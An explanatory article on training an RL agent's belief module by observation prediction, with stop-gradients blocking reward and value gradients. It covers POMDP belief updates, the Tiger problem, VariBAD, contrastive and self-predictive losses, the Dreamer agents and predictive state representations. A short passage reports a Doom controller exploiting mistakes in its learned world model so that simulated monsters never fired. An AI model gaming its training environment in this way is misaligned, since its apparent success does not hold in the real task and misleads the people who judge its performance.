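# Training an agent's belief module on prediction alone, with reward and value gradients blocked

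## Belief states, memory and blocked gradients

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. In many tasks the agent cannot see everything that matters. For example, a robot may see only one stretch of corridor at a time. Such an agent needs a memory of what it has seen and done, and its designers must choose which signal trains that memory. In the simplest designs that signal is reward, so the memory changes in whatever way improves the agent's score.

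An alternative is to train the memory only to predict observations. A separate part of the agent learns from reward to choose actions, and it can read the memory but not alter it. This is attractive because the memory would track what is probably true of the world, in a form that people can inspect. But a memory trained without regard to reward may be less useful to the agent.

### Partially observable tasks

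The standard formal model of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components:

- a set S of states the world can be in
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′
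- a reward function R(s, a)
- a set Ω of possible observations
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o once action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent receives observations and never the state itself. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

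Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot in a large office building, where many corridors look alike and the robot sometimes overshoots a turn. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Remembering the most likely location helps but isn't enough, because a lost robot should look for a landmark, and a best guess doesn't show how uncertain the robot is. For example, the robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance of the fifth.

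What the agent needs is a probability for every state, given everything it has observed and done so far. This distribution is the belief state, b. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of reaching s′ after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O(s′, a, o) then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to one.

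### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small example that has since become a standard test. An agent stands before two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

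The agent begins with a probability of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left. It then listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in Bayes' rule leaves the old belief unchanged. The weight for "left" is 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.425 and the weight for "right" is 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075. Dividing the weight for "left" by their total, 0.50, gives a belief of 0.85. If a second sound also comes from the left, the weights are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief rises to about 0.97. If the second sound had come from the right instead, the weights would have been equal and the belief would have returned to 0.50.

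If the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right-hand door brings an average reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). This is −45 when p is 0.50, −6.5 when p is 0.85 and about +6.7 when p is 0.97. One sound is therefore not enough to justify opening a door, since listening again lowers the reward by only 1. For an unlimited run of such problems, with later rewards counting for less, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. When they cut the accuracy of listening to 65%, the required difference rose to five.

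### Why the belief is enough

An agent that holds the correct belief state can discard its history without loss. The expected reward of an action is the sum of b(s) R(s, a) over all states s, so it depends on the past only through the belief b. The probabilities of the next observation also depend on the past only through b, and the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The designer can therefore treat the belief as the state of a fully observable decision problem, whose best policy is also the best policy for the original task.

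Kaelbling and colleagues accordingly split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which maps beliefs to actions. The reward function R does not appear in Bayes' rule above, so the estimator does not depend on it. If the agent also observes its reward, the estimator treats that reward as evidence about the state, like any other observation. Blocking reward and value gradients restores this split in agents that have to learn both parts.

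An agent can act optimally if it tracks the full belief state, but it doesn't always need to. In the Tiger problem, it can act perfectly by keeping a running count of left and right sounds, without computing probabilities. That count still determines the belief, but in a more complex task, an agent could act optimally with a memory that leaves out large parts of the belief. For example, if each listen also gave a faint indication of whether it was raining outside, the full belief state would include a probability of rain, which no good policy would use.

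### Why deep agents learn a summary instead

Computing the belief exactly requires T and O, which means knowing the model of the environment, as Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*. An agent that learns only from interaction does not have this model. The exact update also has to sum over the whole state space at every step and store a probability for each state, as Lambrechts notes in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Liège. This is difficult with many states and generally impossible with continuous ones.

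Deep reinforcement-learning agents, which are built from neural networks, learn a summary of their history. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) traces the main steps. Early agents stacked the last few frames and kept nothing older. The DRQN agent of 2015 processed one frame at a time and carried a hidden state forward in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. In 2020, GTrXL added gates that made transformers stable enough for reinforcement learning. A transformer has direct access to a stretch of past inputs instead of compressing them step by step. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) reports that recurrent networks and transformers remain the most widely used memories, although transformers have had a more modest effect in reinforcement learning than elsewhere in machine learning.

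A recurrent network computes its new summary z from the old summary, the last action and the latest observation. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the belief in place of z. Zhao and colleagues make the two more alike by writing the belief update in logarithms and leaving out the divisor. The new log-belief is then a transformed version of the old one plus a term that depends only on the new observation. For listening in the Tiger problem, the transformation leaves the old log-belief unchanged, so each sound from the left adds log(0.85/0.15), about 1.73, to the log-odds that the tiger is on the left. A linear recurrent network could do this exactly, but in general the transformation is nonlinear and a linear network can only approximate it.

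A network can hold a belief state, but whether training produces one depends on which errors the training corrects. The belief module is the part of the agent that turns history into the summary z, whether or not z is a good belief. The policy head is the part that reads z and chooses actions. It often includes a value estimator, a network that predicts future reward.

### Gradients and how to stop them

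A neural network learns by reducing a loss, a number that is higher when the network performs worse. For each adjustable parameter, the gradient measures how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Two losses train the policy head. The policy loss makes actions more probable in proportion to how well things went after the agent took them. The value loss is the squared gap between the forecast of future reward and a better-informed target, typically the reward just received plus the forecast made one step later. Both depend on the head's output, which depends on z, which in turn depends on the parameters φ of the belief module. By the chain rule of calculus,

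∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂z × ∂z/∂φ

so unless something intervenes, the policy and value losses reach back and change the memory as well. The updates that they produce are the task gradients.

Stop-gradient blocks the reward and value gradients. JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, defines it as a function that returns its input unchanged but counts as a constant when gradients are computed. The documentation gives the example of x² at x = 3, where the value is 9 with or without stop-gradient, but the gradient is 6 without it and 0 with it. When stop-gradient is placed between the belief module and the policy head, the head still receives z unchanged, but ∂z/∂φ is set to zero for the policy and value losses. The agent acts exactly as it would with the same parameters and no stop-gradient, but its later learning differs.

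A design is blocked when a stop-gradient lies on the path from the policy and value losses to the belief module. Value learning commonly uses a stop-gradient for another purpose, to hold the target still while the forecast moves towards it, so finding one in an agent's code does not show that the memory is blocked. In a worked example in JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* guide, the correct update to three parameters is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). Without the stop-gradient on the target, the update is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2), which pushes the first parameter the wrong way.

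### Three wirings

The belief module can also have its own predictive loss, which measures the error in forecasting observations or some encoding of them. A small predictor network attached to z usually makes these forecasts. The parts can then be connected in three ways.

| Wiring | Belief module learns from | Policy head learns from | Predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training | Policy and value losses | Policy and value losses | No predictor |
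| Joint training | Predictive loss, and policy and value losses | Policy and value losses | Predictive loss |
| Blocked training | Predictive loss only | Policy and value losses | Predictive loss |

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, built three agents that differ in which gradients train the recurrent encoder. In their main agent, the policy gradient trains the policy network but is blocked from the encoder. Their baseline, a well-known design called RL², is trained end-to-end and has the same architecture except for the predictor networks. The third agent, which they call "joint RL", trains the encoder on both the policy gradient and the predictive loss. The blocked agent's encoder learns to predict the next reward as well as the next observation, so reward-prediction gradients do reach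 it. Unlike task gradients, these train the encoder to forecast rewards accurately rather than to obtain larger ones, but they still favour information relevant to reward.

Other recent agents block task gradients but do not train on observation prediction alone. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, study agents that must cooperate with an unfamiliar partner who is often out of view. A stop-gradient keeps the policy loss from directly changing the agent's belief about the partner, but the belief network trains on logs of the partner's actual positions and actions. The belief network and the policy also share an observation encoder, so task gradients may still affect the belief through the encoder. Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, blocks the policy loss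 from shaping one internal variable but lets it shape another.

Freezing a belief module keeps task gradients out but also stops it from learning to predict. A blocked module, by contrast, keeps learning from new observations as the policy improves and takes the agent to new places. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares an encoder trained end-to-end from reward with two pretrained encoders, one frozen and one fine-tuned at a tenth of the normal learning rate.

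### What each comparison measures

Going from end-to-end to blocked training changes two things at once: it adds a predictive loss and it removes the task gradients from the belief module. Joint training is the step in between. For any score, be it a measure of belief quality or the agent's return (the total reward it collects in an episode),

blocked − end-to-end = (joint − end-to-end) + (blocked − joint)

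Comparing joint training with end-to-end training shows the effect of adding prediction, and comparing blocked training with joint training shows the effect of blocking the reward and value gradients.

As a hypothetical example, the error in the belief might be 0.30 with end-to-end training, 0.12 with joint training and 0.11 with blocked training. Without the joint agent, researchers would see only that error fell by 0.19 and might attribute the drop to the block, when prediction accounts for 0.18 of it. Opposite effects can also cancel. If prediction raises return by 20 points and the block lowers it by 20, blocked and end-to-end agents will score the same, and the block will appear not to reduce return.

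The subtraction is fair only if the agents otherwise match in network size, data and tuning. Joint training, unlike blocked training, also requires choosing a weight for the task gradients relative to the predictive loss in the belief module. At a weight of zero, joint training becomes blocked training. A comparison therefore tests blocking against one weight, and a badly chosen weight can make blocking look better than it is.

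### Readability and performance

This section reviews the evidence on whether blocking task gradients makes the belief state more accurate and easier to read, and what it makes worse, if anything.

The readability argument for blocking reward and value gradients starts from the fact that a correct belief is sufficient for good actions but not necessary. Task gradients favour a memory that leads to good actions, and such a memory need not contain anything an outsider would recognise as a probability. Lambrechts trained recurrent networks on reward alone and estimated how much information their hidden states carried about the correct belief. During training, the amount rose for variables that mattered to the task and fell for those that did not. This is acceptable if return is all that matters, but it is a problem for someone who wants to find out what the agent takes to be true, including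 about matters its reward ignores. Kuo and colleagues give medical decision support and disaster response as areas where agents must act on limited information and where understanding their internal representations would help make them safe. A belief that does not depend on one particular reward might also be reusable when the task changes.

Blocking reward and value gradients may hurt performance. A belief module has limited capacity, and reward is the only signal for which details are worth keeping. Without it, the module may spend capacity predicting details that don't affect the task, such as rain. A more readable belief state can also earn a lower return. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a small pilot, with three random seeds, in which one recurrent agent kept explicit running estimates of its uncertainty and another kept an ordinary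 summary. The ordinary summary earned the higher return on easy episodes, and the explicit version did best when the test observations were noisier than those in training. The pilot did not test blocked gradients, but its result is a reason to measure readability and return separately.

Reward still affects the belief module indirectly when reward and value gradients are blocked. It shapes the policy, which determines where the agent goes and so which observations the belief module learns from. If the agent learns to avoid a room, its belief module will get little training in predicting what is in it.

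## How a belief module is trained on prediction alone

One round of blocked training usually goes as follows:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a buffer stores the observations, actions and rewards.
2. The belief module reads a batch of stored sequences and produces a summary zₜ for every time step t.
3. A predictor network turns each zₜ into a forecast, and the predictive loss measures how wrong the forecast is.
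4. The gradient of this loss updates the predictor. It also runs back through the earlier steps of each sequence and updates the belief module's parameters φ.
5. The policy head reads the summaries through a stop-gradient, and the policy and value losses update only the head.

Designs differ mainly in what the predictor forecasts. With a generative loss, it outputs the observation itself. With a contrastive loss, it distinguishes the observation that actually came next from a false one. With a self-predictive loss, it forecasts the encoding that the module will produce at the next step.

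### Generative losses

The simplest generative loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the observation that then arrived:

L = −log p(oₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

In the Tiger problem, if the agent has heard one sound from the left, the correct belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. If the agent listens again, the next sound will come from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. A predictor that outputs 0.745 has an average loss of 0.57. If the belief module had lost the first sound, the best prediction would be 0.50, with an average loss of 0.69. The gradient therefore trains the module to retain the first sound, even though the loss doesn't include reward.

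*Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to images from simulated 3D rooms and mazes. A convolutional network compresses each frame into a vector eₜ. A GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, combines these vectors with the past actions into zₜ. Another convolutional network then predicts the next frame from zₜ and the action. This predictor can represent only the average of the possible next frames. If a monster is equally likely to appear on the left or on the right, the predicted frame shows a faint monster on each side.

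### The variational encoder in VariBAD

In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) built an agent whose belief module outputs a probability distribution. They designed it for families of related tasks, where the agent has to find out which task it is in. One of their tests is a 5 × 5 grid with a goal in an unknown cell. The agent observes its position but can tell only from the reward that it has reached the goal.

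VariBAD's recurrent encoder takes the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a distribution over a short vector m that represents the task. The distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each component of m, which has five components in the grid. The policy receives this distribution along with the current state, so its input includes the agent's uncertainty about the task as well as its best guess.

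The encoder learns by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. If qₜ is the distribution over m after t steps and τ is the whole trajectory, including the part after t, then

ELBOₜ = E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

where E is an average over values of m drawn from qₜ. The name comes from the fact that this quantity never exceeds the log-probability of the trajectory under the model, which is too costly to compute directly.

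The first term rewards accurate prediction. A decoder network receives m and gives a probability to every state and reward in the trajectory, and the term adds up their logarithms:

log p(τ | m) = log p(s₀ | m) + Σᵢ [log p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, m) + log p(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, m)]

The decoder also has to predict steps the encoder has not yet read, so the encoder learns to infer things about places the agent has not visited.

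The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. VariBAD uses the previous belief as the starting point for the new one, as Bayes' rule does. For one component of m, the divergence is

KL = log(σₜ₋₁ / σₜ) + (σₜ² + (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)²) ÷ (2σₜ₋₁²) − ½

If the mean moves from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.82. If neither changes, it is zero. A change of belief therefore raises the ELBO only if it improves the prediction term by more than the KL divergence.

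At each training step, the program draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and sets m = μ + σε. Computing m this way lets the gradient pass from the decoder's errors back to μ and σ. The program does this for many values of t, so the encoder learns to form a belief from both short and long histories.

The full objective in *VariBAD* adds the agent's expected return to the ELBO terms, with a weight λ between them, so it describes joint training. In their experiments, however, Zintgraf and colleagues did not backpropagate the reinforcement-learning loss through the encoder. They found that doing so was "typically unnecessary", and that omitting it made training considerably faster, removed the need to choose λ and prevented interference between the two sets of gradients. They also trained the policy on only the latest trajectories, while the encoder used a larger store.

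VariBAD relies on the hidden task staying the same throughout. Kuo and colleagues adapted the design to hidden states that can change, such as a tiger that moves between doors. Their encoder also outputs a distribution and learns from an ELBO with a similar KL term, but the decoders predict only one step ahead.

### Contrastive losses

Contrastive predictive coding, or CPC, avoids drawing images altogether. A classifier receives the summary zₜ and the encoding e of some observation, and outputs a probability D that this observation really occurred k steps later. Guo and colleagues added the actions that the agent took in between. For one real observation and one false one, the loss is

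L = −log D(zₜ, aₜ … aₜ₊ₖ₋₁, eₜ₊ₖ) − log(1 − D(zₜ, aₜ … aₜ₊ₖ₋₁, e⁻))

where eₜ₊ₖ encodes the real observation and e⁻ the false one. Their training loop has seven steps:

1. Draw a batch of stored sequences of observations and actions.
2. Encode every observation as a vector, and run the belief module over each sequence to get z at every time step.
3. For each time step t, pick a random horizon k between 1 and a maximum. They tested maximums of 1 and 30.
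4. Start a second GRU from zₜ and feed it the next k actions, but none of the observations that followed.
5. Give the classifier the output of this GRU together with the real encoding eₜ₊ₖ, with 1 as the correct answer.
6. Give it the same output together with an encoding drawn at random from the rest of the batch, with 0 as the correct answer.
7. Average the losses over the batch and take one gradient step on all the networks.

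The best possible classifier outputs

D = p(e | history, actions) ÷ [p(e | history, actions) + p(e)]

where p(e) is how common the observation is in the data as a whole. In the Tiger example, if half of all sounds come from the left, the best output for a second sound from the left is 0.745 ÷ (0.745 + 0.50), or about 0.60. For a sound from the right, it is about 0.34. To reach these values, the belief module has to carry whatever in the history changes the odds of future observations. This is how a contrastive loss can capture a whole distribution where frame prediction captures only an average. On the other hand, the classifier needs only enough information to tell the real observation from the false one, and Guo and colleagues note that frame prediction is better at picking up details.

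Without the actions, the classifier has to average over everything the agent might do next. For example, it would have to make the same forecast at a junction whether the agent was about to turn left or right. Guo and colleagues tested this version by feeding the second GRU a constant in place of the actions. They found that both actions and long horizons were critical for accurate beliefs in visually complex environments.

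Their modules learned only from prediction. There was no reward and no policy to train, because the data came from an agent that chose actions at random and repeated each one for up to five steps.

### Self-predictive losses

A self-predictive loss removes the observation from the target as well. The version that Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, study is

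L = ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − z̄ₜ₊₁‖²

Here g is the predictor and z̄ₜ₊₁ is the encoding of the history one step later. The module no longer has to account for every pixel, because it can leave unpredictable details out of the encoding. But it can also leave out everything, a failure called representational collapse. If the module outputs the same vector for every history, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero.

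The usual remedy is a stop-gradient on the target. The target is either the module's own current output, treated as a constant, or the output of a second copy of the module whose parameters φ̄ slowly follow the original parameters φ: φ̄ ← cφ̄ + (1 − c)φ, with c between 0 and 1. Either way, the module cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. This stop-gradient, like the one on value targets, does not block task gradients.

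It is not obvious that this should be enough, since a constant encoding still has zero loss. Ni and colleagues prove that training won't reach it in a simplified case. Suppose that the encoding is a linear function of a vector h of recent observations and actions, z = φᵀh, that the predictor is also linear, g = Aᵀz + Bᵀa, and that A and B are always at their best values for the current φ. Let ε be the prediction error. Because A is at its best value, the error is uncorrelated with the encoding:

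E[z εᵀ] = 0

The gradient for the encoder is 2 E[h εᵀ] Aᵀ. Multiplying it by φᵀ turns h into z and gives 2 E[z εᵀ] Aᵀ, which is therefore also zero, so φᵀφ does not change as φ moves in small steps along the gradient. This matrix determines the lengths of the columns of φ and the angles between them, so columns that start out independent stay independent. If the gradient also flowed through the target, it would have an extra term that does not vanish.

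Real agents are not linear, so Ni and colleagues also measured the rank of the encodings, which is roughly the number of independent directions the encodings use. In four simulated-robot tasks, encodings with 50 dimensions started at full rank. When gradients flowed into the target, the rank collapsed and return fell. Encodings trained with stop-gradient targets lost less rank. In 20 partially observable grid tasks, encodings kept their rank only when the target came from the slow-moving copy, and they lost rank during training when the target was the detached current output.

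These agents used joint training, so their measured ranks may be higher than blocked training would produce. A value loss works against collapse, because the value estimator cannot distinguish good situations from bad ones if every history has the same encoding. Blocked training removes this protection. The theorem still covers the blocked case, since it assumes no reinforcement-learning loss.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) builds the theorem's main assumption into its training. It predicts the encoding of the next image, and its target is the encoder's current output, detached from the gradient, without a slow-moving copy. Its predictor has a higher learning rate than the encoder so that the predictor stays close to its best values as the encoder changes.

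### From early world models to Dreamer 4

The split between a predictive network and a controller is older than these losses. Around 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described two interacting recurrent networks, a model and a controller, that could learn in parallel. Kaelbling notes in *Finite-history-window Approach* that Lin and Mitchell used a simpler form of memory, a fixed-width window of recent history, for a pole-balancing task. Such a window needs no training of its own.

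Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, revived the split with larger networks. A world model is a network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to actions, and its memory can serve as a belief module. Their car-racing agent has three parts, which they trained one after another:

- An image encoder compresses each frame into 32 numbers. It learns only from the error in reconstructing the frame.
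- An LSTM predicts a probability distribution over the next frame's code. It learns only from that prediction.
- A linear controller with 867 parameters reads the code and the LSTM's hidden state and chooses the actions. It learns from reward through an evolutionary algorithm, which tries out many variants of the parameters and favours those that score well.

The evolutionary algorithm uses no gradients, so there are no task gradients to block. The encoder and the LSTM learned from 10,000 random drives and then stayed frozen while the controller learned. The LSTM's hidden state still helped the controller, which scored 632 on average when it read only the code of the current frame and 906 when it also read the hidden state.

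The Dreamer agents keep training the world model while the policy learns. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) alternates between training the world model on stored experience, training the policy on trajectories generated by the world model, and running the agent to collect more experience. The world model learns from a generative or contrastive loss, together with reward prediction and a KL term.

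In the original Dreamer, task gradients pass through the world model without changing it. Dreamer backpropagates from its value estimates through the imagined steps to compute how a small change in an action would affect later rewards. It uses the result to update only the policy's parameters and holds the world model's constant, which has the same effect on the world model as a stop-gradient.

DreamerV2, from *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), learns its model from images and rewards. The paper contrasts this with MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns its model through task-specific value gradients. DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), extended the approach to more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them.

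Hauri and Zenke write out DreamerV3's losses. The summary has a recurrent part h and a random part s. Three terms reward the model for reconstructing the current observation, predicting the reward and predicting whether the episode continues:

−log p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, sₜ) − log p(cₜ | hₜ, sₜ)

Two further terms compare the distribution q over s after the model has received the observation with its forecast p from before. In these formulas, sg marks a stop-gradient:

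max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p)) and max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p)))

The first term trains the forecast to match the encoding, and the second trains the encoding to be easier to forecast. Neither has any effect once the divergence is below 1. The stop-gradients determine which part of the world model each term trains. They do not block task gradients, which are absent because none of the five terms contains a policy or value loss. A later variant, *MuDreamer* (2024), lets some task gradients in by training the world model to predict values and past actions instead of reconstructing images.

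Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone. It learns in three phases, and different gradients reach the world model in each:

1. A video compressor learns to reconstruct partly masked frames and then stays fixed. A transformer learns to predict the compressed video, given the player's actions where the data include them.
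2. The transformer continues to learn from video prediction. It now also learns to predict rewards and to imitate the recorded player's actions, and the gradients of both losses reach its parameters.
3. Reinforcement learning begins, inside the world model's own predictions. It updates only the policy and value heads, and the transformer stays fixed.

In Dreamer 4's second phase, the policy and reward heads read from special inputs that the rest of the transformer cannot read. The task therefore cannot directly alter the predicted video, but the imitation loss that trains the policy still changes the parameters that produce the video. Reinforcement learning does not change these parameters. Updating the whole transformer in the third phase, with its earlier losses still in place, brought small additional benefits but required more compute.

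### Modules that predict reward and modules that never see it

Most of these modules learn from reward prediction as well as from observations.

| Design | Predicts reward? | Do policy or value losses change the module? |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | No | No policy to train |
| Ha and Schmidhuber, car racing | No | No |
| Ha and Schmidhuber, Doom | Predicts death, which ends the reward | No |
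| Zintgraf and colleagues, as tested | Yes | No |
| Kuo and colleagues, main agent | Yes | No |
| Dreamer, DreamerV2, DreamerV3 | Yes | No |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes, from the second phase | Imitation loss only |

The Doom agent is a borderline case because its LSTM predicts whether the agent will die in the next frame. The agent's reward is the number of time steps it survives, so predicting death amounts to predicting reward.

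Sometimes a module needs to predict reward to form the right belief. In VariBAD's grid, the goal's position doesn't affect how the agent moves, so it doesn't affect the states the agent observes. If the decoder predicted only states, the loss would not train the encoder to represent the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues could read the agent's belief about each cell from the reward decoder's predictions. The probability of reward fell to zero in the cells the agent had searched, and the uncertainty in m dropped to almost nothing once the agent found the goal.

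Reward prediction also affects which details a module keeps. Ha and Schmidhuber found that their image encoder reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls in Doom but failed to reproduce important road tiles in the racing game. They suggest that training it together with a model that predicts rewards would make it focus on relevant parts of the image, but might make it harder to reuse for a new task. In *Dreamer-CDP*, performance fell when Hauri and Zenke stopped the reward predictor's gradients. The success of a module that predicts reward is therefore weak evidence that one predicting only observations would succeed, even if neither receives gradients from the policy and value losses.

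### Training on the hidden state itself

If the designer can look up the hidden state during training, the belief module can learn to predict it directly. Yang and colleagues do this in PIP, their agent for cooperating with unfamiliar partners, using a separate recurrent network that takes in the agent's own observations and makes two kinds of prediction.

The belief module predicts where the partner is now and where it will be up to 20 steps later, as a probability for each coarse cell of the map. The training target for this prediction gives a weight of 0.4 to a spread of probability around the partner's true cell and 0.6 to all the cells the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it. The module also predicts what the partner will do. One output predicts its actions over the next nine steps, with nearer steps counting for more, and another predicts its general tendencies after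 that.

The policy receives the detached belief vector and a number for how uncertain the location forecast is. A linear layer converts both into an adjustment to the policy's memory. This layer starts at zero, so at first the agent acts as if it had no belief module. The agent gradually learns to use the information through the policy loss.

The outputs have a clear meaning, but they are not quite belief states. Mixing reachable cells into the target spreads the forecast beyond what the evidence supports. The loss, KL(forecast ‖ target), has the opposite effect, because it penalises putting probability in unlikely cells more than making the forecast too narrow. A forecast probability of 0.6 therefore need not mean that the partner is in that cell 60% of the time. The method also covers only hidden facts that someone has labelled, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such labels may be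 costly or hard to obtain outside simulations.

In a cooking game with 12 unfamiliar partners, PIP averaged 249.0 points in an open kitchen, while the best of six other methods averaged 165.5. It also led by 125.8 to 77.3 in a ring-shaped kitchen and by 78.1 to 61.5 in a hallway layout. In a fourth layout, its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was well within the margin of error. PIP also had the highest mean score in another cooking game and in a mining game. The 66 people who played with it and two other agents ranked it first most often.

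Part of this gain comes from a better way of generating practice partners. In the open kitchen, adding the belief module without the improved partners raised the score from 163.3 to 183.1, with standard errors of 10.6 and 12.3, so the improvement could be chance. With the improved partners, adding the module raised the score from 181.6 to 249.0. The finished agent also used its beliefs, since its reward fell when Yang and colleagues set the belief message to zero. The drop was largest with the partners who were out of view most often.

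In another test, they sent the supervised gradients into the same baseline agent's shared policy memory, training it to predict the partner's location and current action. The agent's score dropped from 163.3 to 88.7, while the agent with a separate belief module and the same practice partners scored 183.1. This suggests that mixing prediction and policy learning in one memory can hurt performance. But the two predicting agents also differed in architecture and in the actions they had to predict, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stop-gradient.

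### The policy still chooses the data

Even with the task gradients blocked, reward still affects the belief module, because it shapes the policy, and the policy determines which trajectories the module trains on. The objective in *VariBAD*, for example, averages over trajectories that the agent's own policy produces.

For one-step prediction, the policy changes only how often each situation appears. Given the whole history and the next action, the environment alone determines the probabilities of the next observation, so the correct forecast is the same under every policy. A module with enough capacity and varied enough data would learn the same forecasts whatever the agent was trying to achieve. A module with limited capacity will be more accurate in the situations the policy visits often.

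Forecasts over several steps can depend on the policy even when they are conditioned on actions. Suppose a Tiger agent listens and then opens the right-hand door only if it has heard the tiger on the left. A contrastive classifier given the action sequence "listen, open right" can infer what the agent heard, and can then do well with less information in the belief module. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using random actions, which contain no information about what the agent has observed.

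Ha and Schmidhuber point out that random data are limited in harder environments, because an agent reaches some parts of the world only after it has learned to act well. They propose alternating between collecting data, training the model and training the controller, as the Dreamer agents later did. They also suggest rewarding the agent for finding situations that the model predicts badly, so that the policy would collect data the model lacks.

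When the policy learns inside the model's own predictions, reward can also train it to exploit the model's mistakes. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom controller this way, and in early experiments it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. At the lowest level of randomness they tested, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 out of 2,100 time steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, where a random policy survived for 210. At a higher level of randomness, it survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

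An agent that keeps acting in the real environment can correct such mistakes, because the situations it seeks out become new training data. Dreamer 4 learns from a fixed set of recordings, so Hafner and colleagues instead penalise its policy for moving too far from the one it learned by imitation.

The choice of data also complicates comparisons between blocked and joint training. If agents trained in these two ways learn different policies, their belief modules train on different experience, and one agent's beliefs may be more accurate only because it explored more. Training both modules on the same recorded sequences would remove this difference, but would also remove one of the ways the block affects an agent in practice, which is by changing the experience it collects.

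## What theory says prediction preserves and reward discards

In blocked training, a belief module will learn the belief state only if accurate prediction requires it. Exact prediction does require it, except for differences between hidden states that no observation could ever reveal. A summary that gives the right probability for every sequence of future observations, under every sequence of actions, determines the rest of the belief state.

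### Predictions as a description of state

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) proposed describing the state of a system entirely by predictions of what an agent would observe. Such a description, called a predictive state representation (PSR), consists of the probabilities of tests. A test is a possible sequence of future actions and observations, such as "listen, hear left, listen, hear left", and its probability is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The test fixes the actions in advance, so they reveal nothing about what the agent has seen.

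If the agent's belief is b, the probability of a test q is

p(q) = Σₛ b(s) u(q, s)

where u(q, s) is the probability of the test's observations when the world starts in state s. Every test probability is therefore a weighted sum of the belief, with weights that do not depend on the agent's history. Some tests are redundant because their weights are combinations of other tests' weights. A largest possible set of non-redundant tests is a core set, and the probabilities of its tests determine the probabilities of all the others. Littman and Sutton showed that a system never needs more of these predictions than there are states in the smallest POMDP that describes it. Some systems with a finite core set have no finite POMDP at all, as *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) points out, so PSRs are the more general description.

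If there are as many core tests as states, the sums can be solved for the belief. In the Tiger problem, where p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the probability that the next sound comes from the left is

0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.70p

A forecast of 0.745 is therefore possible only if p is 0.85.

If there are fewer core tests than states, some different beliefs lead to identical predictions. The simplest cause is a pair of hidden states with the same observable futures. Another cause is a state whose futures are an even mixture of those of two other states. An agent certain of that state makes the same predictions as one evenly split between the other two.

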